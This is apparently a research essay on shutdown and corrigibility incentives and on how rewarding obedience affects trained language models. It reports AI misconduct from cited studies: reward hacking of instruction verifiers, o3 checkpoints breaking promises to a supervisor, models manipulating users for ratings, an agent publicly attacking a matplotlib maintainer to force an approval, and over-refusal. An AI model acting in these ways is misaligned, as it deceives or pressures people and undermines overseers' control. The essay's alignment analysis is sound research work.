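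A better default than staying in the dock would help. In the gridworld, the default was to go and ask the mother. For the robot, it might be to deliver by the standard route and report every fault. An order would then count if a robot following that default would have received it. The shout about the wet floor would count if the standard route crosses that floor. The AI would have to predict what people would have said to a robot that followed the default, and the designer would have to choose the default in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a large concession because people give orders to change what a running system does.

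### Obeying whatever comes without steering it

Causal indifference avoids the disobedience. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) explains it with a three-sided die that the AI never sees. Two of the sides are extremely unlikely. If the first comes up, a hidden mechanism stops the shutdown button from going down, even if someone pushes it. If the second comes up, the mechanism presses the button. On the third side, which nearly always comes up, the button works normally. The AI's utility function counts only the two rare cases, using its task utility in the first and its shutdown utility in the second. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in those cases, so the AI has no reason to do either.

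If the two cases have equal weight, the robot values just delivering at ½ × 10 + ½ × 12 = 11 and provoking an order at ½ × 7 + ½ × 12 = 9.5. Raising the shutdown payoff to 1,000 adds the same amount to both values. Once the robot sees whether the button is down, it pursues the matching goal, so it obeys even an order it happened to cause.

It also prepares for orders, which the older indifference design did not. In the building-site example, the AI now values machines that halt on command at about 11 and machines that ignore the command at −489.

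However, the AI acts as though people's intentions had no effect on whether the button gets pressed. Even if the operator's finger is already on the button, it will accept a bet, at slightly better than even odds, that the button stays up. Taylor's other problem, which is worse, is that if the button jams, people who tried to press it may use bombs to stop the AI instead. The AI cares about its task in that case, which gives it a reason to manipulate people beforehand so that they won't resist.

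*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, in which Taylor formalises an idea of Chris Olah's, uses the real probability that people press the button instead of fixed weights. This can produce odd behaviour, as in a game where an AI can make a paperclip in each of ten steps or shut down for good, and people press the button once it has made eight. The AI scores a point per paperclip if nobody presses, and a point per step of shutdown if somebody does. It could score 7 by making seven paperclips and stopping. A commenter calculated that it would instead keep making paperclips until the press in five games out of nine and shut down immediately in the other four, for an average score of about 1.1. Shutting down immediately would score 10 if people pressed the button, but it scores 0 because they only press after eight paperclips.

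Another commenter showed that the AI ignores warnings. Suppose people will press the button if a coin lands heads, and the AI sees the coin before it chooses what to make. A paperclip is worth 3 if they press, and a staple is worth 2 if they don't. Making paperclips on heads and staples on tails would earn 2.5 on average, but the AI always makes paperclips and averages 1.5.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. The designer chooses a default action and estimates how the delicate part would develop after it. The AI then scores every possible action as if the delicate part had developed that way, so it gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing that part.

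In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the short path only if the person has fallen in for some other reason, and otherwise takes the long one. Likewise, if the operator's decision were treated as delicate, the robot would get no credit for making an order to stop more likely, but would obey once the order came.

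An AI with no incentive to steer people can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated content recommenders whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, which occurred to some extent even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if such side effects are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues consider hard to prove. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects that the method needs to separate, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

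Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe a subtler failure. A video game's AI matches new players with stronger opponents who carry either a plain sword or an equally good but expensive mace. Losing to the mace makes players overrate it and teaches them how to use it. The designer tells the AI to ignore its effect on players' opinions of the weapons. But opinion and skill always change together in its data, so it may attribute the extra mace sales to skill and keep promoting the mace. A robot told to ignore its effect on the operator's decision could make the same mistake with the operator's mood or workload. In the comments, researchers behind the original method replied that they had only claimed to remove the AI's incentive to influence people, not the influence itself. Armstrong answered that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because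 the AI can learn to act as though it were manipulating people on purpose.

### What people need to know

Carey and Everitt set three conditions from the person's side. The AI must be obedient, shutting down properly whenever the person asks, even when they normally wouldn't ask. It must keep the person vigilant, so that they ask for shutdown whenever stopping looks better. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not leave the person below a neutral level of 0 on average, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

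Together, these conditions guarantee that the AI does the person no harm on average. Whenever stopping looks better, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop and an obedient AI complies. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as if the AI always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping is no worse than 0.

Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose half its users value the conversation at 1 and the other half at −1. A chatbot that obeys users without influencing their decisions is worth 0.5 on average, because the second group ends the conversation. Another chatbot might manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then do the opposite of what they ask. It stops exactly when it should, but only if it is right about what its users want. If they come to care about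 having their requests obeyed, it fails them every time.

The three conditions do less to stop an AI from *causing* orders. A vigilant person may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, so a chatbot given extra reward for shutting down could bore all its users into ending the conversation and still meet every condition. Caution does limit harmful provocation, because if the robot rams shelves to get itself stopped, the damage still counts after it stops. The result guarantees only that people are no worse off with the AI, so they may still get little work out of it.

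Every method that makes an AI ignore its influence is also weak at keeping the operator vigilant. According to Carey and Everitt, causal indifference gives the AI no incentive to inform people properly. In their counterexample, the AI gets a small benefit from manipulating the operator. A causally indifferent AI does so and obeys whatever order follows, but a manipulated operator sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want. The operator's average utility is −0.25, which is worse than if the AI had never run.

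Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference works if it happens to leave people vigilant. People might stay vigilant if they have their own instruments and inspectors. Where they depend on the AI for information, the designer has to give it a reason to speak up, which also gives it a reason to influence their decisions. If the robot earns a point each time the operator stops it because of a true report, it will choose the reports most likely to get it stopped. Giving it a point for every true report, whatever the operator decides, will lead it to report every scuff, and the operator will soon stop reading the reports.

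Rewarding vigilance directly would fix both problems, but vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the person. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers could specify what is good for the person, they could have the AI maximise that instead. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, tools that detect lying from a model's internal workings, and rewards for keeping effects small or reversible.

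### Choosing which order comes

An AI can also influence the content of an order. Suppose the robot could take its parcel to ward A for a payoff of 4, to ward B for 10 or to ward C for 6. If its supervisor's corrections always send it to A, it has a reason to avoid correction. If the supervisor chooses the ward after reading the robot's report, the robot has a reason to write a report that favours B. When the supervisor then sends it to B, it obeys the correction and gets the payoff of 10.

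The more an order depends on what the AI does or says, the less the AI needs to resist, because some available order is more likely to suit its existing goal. If the robot were equally likely to prefer any of the three wards, a fixed correction would suit it one time in three, while a correction it could steer would suit it every time. A tester who counted only refusals would see a great improvement in obedience, even though the supervisor had lost control of where the parcel went.

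Preventing the AI from changing how often each order comes doesn't solve this. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the reward if the *other* side wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process isn't riggable, but the AI makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, even if a supervisor gave out easy and hard jobs in equal numbers, the AI could arrange to get each kind when that job would earn the most reward.

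Hudson's transformation removes this incentive by scoring each action as if the AI will reject the update. This makes the reward independent of the order, but doesn't identify which orders the AI influenced.

### Measuring legitimate influence

To limit a premium to orders that the AI didn't improperly cause, designers need to know which influence is improper. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a reason to think that mathematics alone can't settle this. Suppose, for example, that an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further one at 100. An AI that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it has more than two steps. The same numbers could apply to an assistant that persuades a reluctant physiotherapy patient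 to start exercising, which most people would judge differently. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing.

A definition therefore has to draw on something besides payoffs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes looking at the AI's incentives, its intent, whether the influence is covert and whether it does harm. But a definition that required either covertness or serious harm would miss a robot that solicits orders by asking a needless question at every corner, because it does so openly and does little harm.

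Methods for measuring an AI's influence on people are at an early stage. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim of winning them over to one side, and others read information cards. Some versions of the model also had instructions to use manipulative techniques. How often the model used these techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and the results varied by topic and country. So a penalty for manipulative-sounding language might not reduce the influence that changes people's orders. The studies' measure of success also combined manipulation with honest persuasion, which a designer would need to separate.

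A definition of legitimate influence that testers can measure in a trained system would settle the dispute. One candidate is to compare the order people give after hearing from the AI with the order they would give after inspecting the facts themselves. The report of a cracked wheel passes this test, because an inspector who saw the wheel would also stop the robot. A needless question that leads to an order fails, and so does a true report that leaves out the patient waiting for the parcel. Testers could check a sample of orders given to two models, one trained with an obedience premium and one without. If the premium didn't increase the number of failures, even when the model had plenty of chances to influence people, designers would have good evidence that the premium was safe for a model of that ability. Testers would also have to count the faults each model causes, because an order to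 stop a robot that was ramming shelves would pass the test too.

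## What instruction-following training does when the orders are fixed

The theorems about causing orders to be given concern planners that pursue the payoffs specified for them. A language model trained with extra reward for obedience has a reason to cause orders only if training has made it pursue that reward, or something close to it.

### Whether a trained model wants its reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* gives a test for whether an AI is a "reward optimizer": it must reliably choose reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward. A robot trained with 12 points for stopping on command and 10 for delivering may fail this test, because it may stop purely out of habit. The size of the difference in points might then affect how quickly it learned the habit, but not how much it wants to be told to stop.

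By 2025, language models were notorious for cheating on coding tests. The essay's follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, argues against the common view that this cheating proves models want reward. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended way to produce high-scoring work, but it hasn't gone after the score itself. When Anthropic nudged a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

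The author also withdrew one of the original arguments, that a system can't learn early in training to seek reward because it doesn't yet know what reward is. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the first step. Since 2022, the author has come to think reward optimizers are more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one.

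One commenter replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 do want to "solve the task", but in a sense that is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, and that includes tampering with the test code. Such a model might never tamper with its reward signal and still be unsafe, for much the same reasons as a model that would. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends.

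A model that seeks reward and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the reward matches those intentions, so it is hard to tell them apart by watching them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only with a restricted tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

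A late checkpoint from o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 between the two checkpoints. In another test, which the researchers present as a hand-picked example, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones.

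These checkpoints came from a run that aimed only at capability, before any safety training, so a released model may behave better. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal. This distinction matters little for the theorem about causing orders, since either model might act on a belief that obeying earns more reward. The experiment makes it hard to maintain that models never act for the sake of reward, but it gave the model no way to bring about an order, so it doesn't show that a model trained with an obedience premium seeks out orders.

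Cheating isn't proof of reward-seeking either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* explains that a model may have learned a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about what earns reward. For the same reason, cheating at obedience doesn't prove that a model is seeking reward.

### A program that checks the order

The closest that developers come to paying more for obedience than for success is reinforcement learning with verifier rewards. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, describe the training loop:

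1. Take an ordinary request from a public collection and add between one and six constraints that a short program can check, such as a word limit.
2. Have the model write 16 replies.
3. Run the programs on each reply and add up the points for the constraints it meets.
4. Adjust the model so that replies that scored above the average for their group become more likely and the others less likely.

One of their prompts is a problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each. For every yuan it takes off the price, the shop sells another 25 pots. The user asks which price cut brings in the most profit. The answer must also be at least 972 words long, use the word "interview" at least five times, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections.

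The solution is a cut of 19.6 yuan, which gives a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The model gets no reward for working that out, because none of the programs checks the answer. One heavily trained model replied with the five required words in bold, over and over.

The model is therefore rewarded only for obeying, not for doing the task. But because the constraints are fixed before it starts writing, it can't gain by asking for or provoking more of them. It also can't gain by making up a constraint and then meeting it, because no program awards a point for that.

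Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models on longer conversations, in which a user makes a request, gets an answer and then asks for a version that meets a constraint. The model still cannot influence the user, because the earlier conversation is part of the prompt. Verifier training therefore tests only how rewarding obedience affects performance on the task.

### More obedience, worse answers

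Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, so even "add" and "the" can each appear only once. Many models write a decent recipe but break the rule, while models trained with verifier rewards tend to follow the rule and write a worse recipe.

Pyatkin and colleagues measured this trade-off in an 8-billion-parameter model. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts with types of constraints that were absent from the model's training. Instruction-following training raised the model's IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge rates answers to general requests, from 33.5 to 21.3. Its arithmetic and general knowledge scores fell by only one to two points, so the model could probably still give good answers but did so less often.

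Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, repeated the experiment with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, some of which reasoned before answering. They rated how well each IFBench reply answered the request. The table gives their averages over five model settings, along with the results of two corrected rewards.

| Study and reward | Constraints met on IFBench (%) | Quality of answers |
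|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues: before training | 25.5 | 33.5 (AlpacaEval) |
| Verifier reward only | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and preference rewards | 30 | 31.6 |
| Yoon and colleagues: before training | 26.98 | 4.51 (out of 10) |
| Verifier reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Verifier reward and likelihood bonus | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Difficult constraints explain part of the loss in quality, since a recipe without repeated words is bound to be poor. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training. In one case, a user asked what a piece of code did and wanted no word repeated more than five times. The original model gave a clear explanation that met the constraint, and a judge rated it 7 out of 10. The trained model replied only "config", which also met the constraint but was rated 1 out of 10.

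Some of the strongest current models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues had three AI judges rate replies from a range of them, with and without the added constraints. All the models answered well without constraints, but when constraints were added, the models that obeyed most often tended to give the worst answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for its explanation in reply to one request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which the benchmark counted as a success even though the judges' score fell to 2.

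That comparison can't show that verifier rewards were the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. The OLMo 3 models provide better evidence, since their developers released versions from before and after the training stage that included these rewards. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints and gave worse answers. But that stage also included other tasks, so the strongest evidence is still the controlled experiment with the five smaller settings.

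It is less clear what these models have learned. A model that answers "config" may have picked up a habit of writing short, safe text, or it may have come to want to be given constraints it can meet. Either would produce the same replies in training, so these results fit Christiano's hope that models can learn to serve requests without learning to want them as well as they fit the fear that models will learn to want them.

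A simple test could help separate the two. Researchers could let a model talk freely with users before and after verifier training, and count how often it invites a constraint that a program could check, such as "Shall I keep this under 100 words?" If the trained version did this much more often, even when users had no use for a limit, that would suggest that training had given it a preference for receiving orders.

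### Paying for the answer as well

The obvious remedy is to reward the model for doing the task well again. Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that scores how much people would like a reply. A reply that meets at least one constraint gains 1 point if it scores above 7, roughly the average, and loses half a point if it doesn't. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. The corrected run may also have been shorter than the original, which would account for some of the difference.

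In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check whether a reply does what the user meant, and rewarded the reply only if it did. To measure cheating, they wrote trap instructions that didn't count toward the training reward. One asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, and a cheating model puts the word "title" there instead of an actual title. Other models filled lists with dummy entries or met a word count by repeating a letter. When only simple scripts decided the reward, a 7-billion-parameter model cheated on as many as 66% of the traps. The intent check cut the cheating rate from 14.53% to 7.60% in the main comparison, so some models still found replies that satisfied both the scripts and the checker.

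Yoon and colleagues avoid using a second judge by measuring how likely the original model would have been to give a reply if it had seen only the request, without the constraints. If the request asks what some code does, "Config" is a very unlikely reply and a proper explanation is a likely one. Before training, the original model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone, and the likelihoods of these two replies set a floor and a ceiling.

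The likelihood is an average log probability, so it is negative, and values nearer zero mean more predictable text. Suppose the floor is −1.5, the ceiling is −0.8, and a reply meets its only constraint. The reply gets the usual 1 point if its likelihood is below −1.5, 1.1 points if it is between the two, and nothing if it is above −0.8. The ceiling exists because the most predictable text is often repetitive. When the researchers simply rewarded likelihood in their smallest model, its average reply grew from 485 tokens, or word pieces, to 1,677, and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

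With both limits, the models met more constraints than before training and answered about as well. Their gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half of the gain from the verifier reward alone, which suggests that much of the larger gain had depended on neglecting the question. A common alternative, a penalty for drifting from the original model, did worse. At the strength that preserved the smallest model's answers, it raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.22 to 23.00, while the likelihood bonus raised it to 28.78. With a strong AI judge instead, the two models tested gave somewhat better answers but met fewer constraints.

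The size of the bonus hardly affected quality. Answers stayed as good as before training at every value Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1. This is probably because this kind of training compares replies within a group and rescales the differences, so when every reply meets its constraints, even a tiny bonus determines which ones the training favours. An ideal planner, by contrast, would treat a bonus of 1 as a thousand times more important than one of 0.001. Designers therefore can't infer the strength of a model's preferences from its reward function, and a premium that is safe according to the threshold formula may not be safe in a trained model.

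### Obeying the letter without a verifier

Verifier rewards aren't the only cause of thin, literal answers. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven ordinary chat models to answer questions under trivial restrictions, such as avoiding commas or the word "the". The answers became 14% to 48% less comprehensive. One model's answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297 when it had to avoid commas. In a smaller sample, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims.

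The models were able to write longer answers under the same restrictions. When three of them answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or "the", they kept between 59% and 96% of its length, compared with 13% to 52% when they saw the restriction from the start. Versions not yet trained to follow instructions showed no consistent loss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction training makes a model's competence depend on a few familiar formats, so a small restriction leads it to give a much shorter kind of answer.

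This is a less worrying explanation than a desire to obey, and it probably accounts for some of the drop that Yoon and colleagues found in leading models. It can't account for the change in their five smaller settings, because the original models faced the same constraints and answered better. Yoon and colleagues may also have understated the loss in quality, because they mostly had a judge score answers one at a time. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured a drop of 3.5% with that method and 23% when the judge compared answers side by side.

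Literalness can also come from reasoning. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), models in a thinking mode tend to read "some" and "or" as a logician would. To a logician, someone who has deleted all the files has also deleted some of them, but a person who asks a model to delete some of the files usually wants to keep the rest. Users may therefore get answers that are technically correct but miss what they meant, according to the paper.

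Other models follow an instruction even when disobeying it would clearly earn more. *The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) offered twelve models imaginary marshmallows over 15 rounds. In one version, a model could take one marshmallow at any time or wait until the end for two, and the user ordered it to take one now. In the other, a model could get 15 marshmallows by taking them at the start or three by waiting, and the user ordered it to wait.

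Seven models mostly obeyed in both versions and nearly always gave the instruction as their reason. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly followed the payoff in both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the order to take the smaller prize but obeyed the order to wait, so a user could still stop them. The remaining model also obeyed, except that it often lost track of the last round.

Ranking an order above 15 marshmallows may not show a large obedience premium, because the marshmallows exist only in the prompt and a model may reasonably care more about its user's wishes than about an imaginary prize. Like Thorstad's dog, a model can prefer obeying an order to disobeying it without wanting to be given the order. Bühler and colleagues give the order in the first message, so we can't tell whether the models would have asked for one. The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 suggests that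 developers can alter how a model weighs orders against payoffs from one release to the next.

### Training on whose instructions count

Verifier rewards can also teach a model which orders to ignore. Developers usually want a model to put instructions from the company that runs it above a user's, and a user's above any in a web page or document. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), one model rewrote half of the user prompts used to train another so that they conflicted with the higher-ranking system prompt. To earn its reward, the model being trained had to work out which instruction prevailed and still help with whatever didn't conflict.

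In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that kept searching for messages to make it break a higher-ranking rule. A program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the rule. The share of conflicts that GPT-5-Mini handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 benchmarks.

Here, a model neglects its task by refusing. A model told to protect a password can score well by refusing whenever it sees one. The researchers therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one about a password that the prompt describes as not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these requests in training, the model resisted attacks slightly better (0.957 instead of 0.941), but its helpfulness on sensitive requests dropped from 0.773 to 0.613. Even the full training lowered the model's win rate against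 an older model in ordinary chat from 0.71 to 0.66, although its science and mathematics scores held steady.

This training is relevant to fabrication, which includes treating a stray sentence in a document as a command. The model learned to resist fake system messages that it hadn't seen in training, and its score on OpenAI's internal test of commands hidden in the output of other programs rose from 0.44 to 1.00. This is good evidence that training can make a model more careful about what counts as an order. But all the false orders came from an attacker, and the model lost reward for following them. The exercises never included a false order that the model would gain by following, which would have given it an incentive to accept the order.

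## Whether trained models seek, provoke or invent orders

In the instruction training described so far, a language model cannot bring about the orders that earn it reward. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained models that can ask a person what to do. Answers to clarifying questions and approvals both count as orders here, so a model that asks for either needlessly is soliciting orders. Most of these experiments reward the question or the finished task, and none rewards obeying the answer more than succeeding. They show how easily a model learns to ask too much, but they are only indirect evidence about an obedience premium.

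### Rewarding a model for asking

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for a figure without saying which of the table's two years it meant. The model could answer at once or ask a simulated user for clarification first. Its main reward was for an accurate final answer, but it could also earn two extra rewards for asking. One depended on how much the user's reply helped a fixed copy of the model predict the correct answer. The other was for asking at the right time. The model gained 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and lost 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one.

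| Extra rewards | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Helpful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The rewards made the model more accurate but also about seven times as likely to ask needlessly, despite the penalty. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 questions, the model with both rewards would query about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. Three in five of its queries would be needless.

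The timing reward explains part of this. If the model thinks a question is ambiguous with probability q, asking earns it 0.6q − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3q. Asking therefore earns more whenever q is above one third, even if the reply doesn't improve the answer. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) used a similar reward, giving 0.5 for asking when a question lacked necessary information, whether or not the final answer was right, and −0.5 for asking when nothing was missing. Under that reward, asking earns more when the probability of missing information is above one half. In both designs, a model that is unsure whether to ask can gain reward from a question that doesn't help the user.

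The habit can also spread to other tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was trained to collaborate with users on jobs involving software tools, and then asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Its developers added one automatic grader that penalised padding, such as follow-up questions, and another that penalised withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead. By contrast, the model that Li and colleagues trained seldom asked questions outside its own domain, doing so for only 5.6% and 9.4% of the items in two sets of general-knowledge questions.

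Other experiments rewarded requests without this side effect. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scored each request for human help and penalised useless ones. The trained models asked more often when they needed help and less often when they didn't. Training on either database queries or software engineering also improved their requests in the other.

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded a booking assistant for asking good questions, as judged by another model, but not for completing the booking. Its task completion rate still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and its conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The training dialogues were deliberately ambiguous, and the rewards were attached to marked points where a question was needed, so the assistant probably had little to gain by asking again. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that because their reward doesn't penalise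 unnecessary questions, a model in another setting could learn to ask long or repetitive ones.

### Putting a price on questions

A model can learn to ask too many questions even if it isn't rewarded for asking. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), a coding agent received vague requests and could question a simulated user. One version was rewarded for finding the right part of the code and for respecting the user's preferences about how to interact. As training went on, it asked more and more questions that took the user considerable effort to answer. It wasn't penalized for taking up the user's time, so it had no incentive to look things up itself.

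Another version also lost 0.1 for each question that took moderate effort to answer and 0.5 for each that took a lot. Its questions rose from 0.5 to 1.2 per session, but most were easy to answer, and it did slightly better at the task (56.3 against 53.4). People with programming experience tried this agent on real software problems. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and in 79% users thought the number of questions was about right, though some complained that it asked too many questions or generic ones.

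That experiment rewarded the agent for succeeding, and the agent asked for orders because they helped it succeed. An assistance-game AI would stop asking once the interruption outweighed the value of the answer, but this agent's reward didn't account for interruptions.

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) put interruptions back into the score, as an explicit penalty for each question. They told a model how many points a question would take off its accuracy score, which ran from 0 to 100, and trained it on the conversations with the highest scores after deductions. For comparison, they told two Gemini models the penalty without training them on it. The table shows how often each model asked a question.

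| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the price | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told the price | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, told the price | 34% | 30% | 22% |

The trained model asked less as the penalty for asking rose, and adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the penalty rose, so a designer can't rely on just stating the penalty in the instructions.

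The right penalty for asking a question is hard to know in advance, so Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, set a budget for the average number of questions and let training adjust the penalty. After each batch of exercises, the penalty rose if the model had averaged more questions than the budget allowed and fell if it had averaged fewer. They counted every question separately, so the model couldn't get around the budget by packing several into one message.

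Before training, their coding model asked 0.86 questions per problem and passed 69% of the tests on average. With a budget of 0.5 questions per problem, it asked about half as many questions and did about as well. With a budget of 0.75, it asked slightly fewer than at the start and its pass rate rose by six or seven percentage points. With budgets of 0.25 and below, it did worse than before training. With budgets of 1.5 and 2, the penalty for asking stayed near zero because the model didn't use its full allowance. A reward for correct code alone therefore didn't make this model ask without limit, although every problem had something missing, ambiguous or contradictory that a question might have cleared up.

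A flat penalty for asking the user can also discourage useful questions. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) found that raising the penalty reduced the demands on users but could make agents worse at their tasks, because they explored less. The researchers instead penalised an agent only when it turned to the user twice in a row without finding out anything for itself in between.

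### Asking twice and handing work over

Approvals resemble the orders in the shutdown theorems more than clarifications do, because approvals determine whether the AI may act. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether agents ask before acting when a policy requires it. In one set of 600 cases that required approval, the model acted without it only twice. In another part of the benchmark, the remaining failures of a Claude model and GPT-OSS were repeated requests for approval that somebody had already given. This is the plainest form of soliciting, but the models may have failed to register the first approval.

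Models also differ greatly in how readily they hand a decision to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with a hint and how often such hints are right. If a wrong decision does four times as much harm as handing the case over, a model should hand it over whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or hand the case over at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B tended to hand cases over even when the hint was almost certainly right.

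DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju corrected this without rewarding the model for asking. They trained one of the smaller models on worked examples that calculated the expected harm of each choice. After that, it chose correctly in almost every case, including in a domain it hadn't trained on. When it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made up its own and was right about 84% of the time. The original differences between models may come from a reward for caution in their training, but they could equally be accidental differences in style. Nobody outside the developers can tell which, because they haven't published the rewards.

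### Provoking people into giving orders

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model misbehaves so that somebody will tell it to stop. The closest evidence comes from models trained on people's approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Using another model to filter out bad conversations during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

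This shows that training can teach a model to influence the person its reward depends on, and to do so selectively enough that an average over all users would hide it. Both points apply to an obedience premium, but the kind of influence rewarded is different, because alarming behaviour lowers a user's rating but makes an order to stop more likely. Training for approval rewards a model for flattering people and steering them towards requests it can easily satisfy, but not for ramming shelves.

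*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts one well-known case in which an autonomous agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and a volunteer who maintains the library turned it down. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

The agent did harm to obtain an approval, which looks a lot like provoking. But it sought the approval as a step towards getting its code accepted, and there is no sign that it valued approval for its own sake. The episode is therefore evidence of what agents may do when success depends on another person's permission. An obedience premium would give an agent another reason to behave this way, even when it didn't need permission to succeed.

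### Inventing or assuming permission

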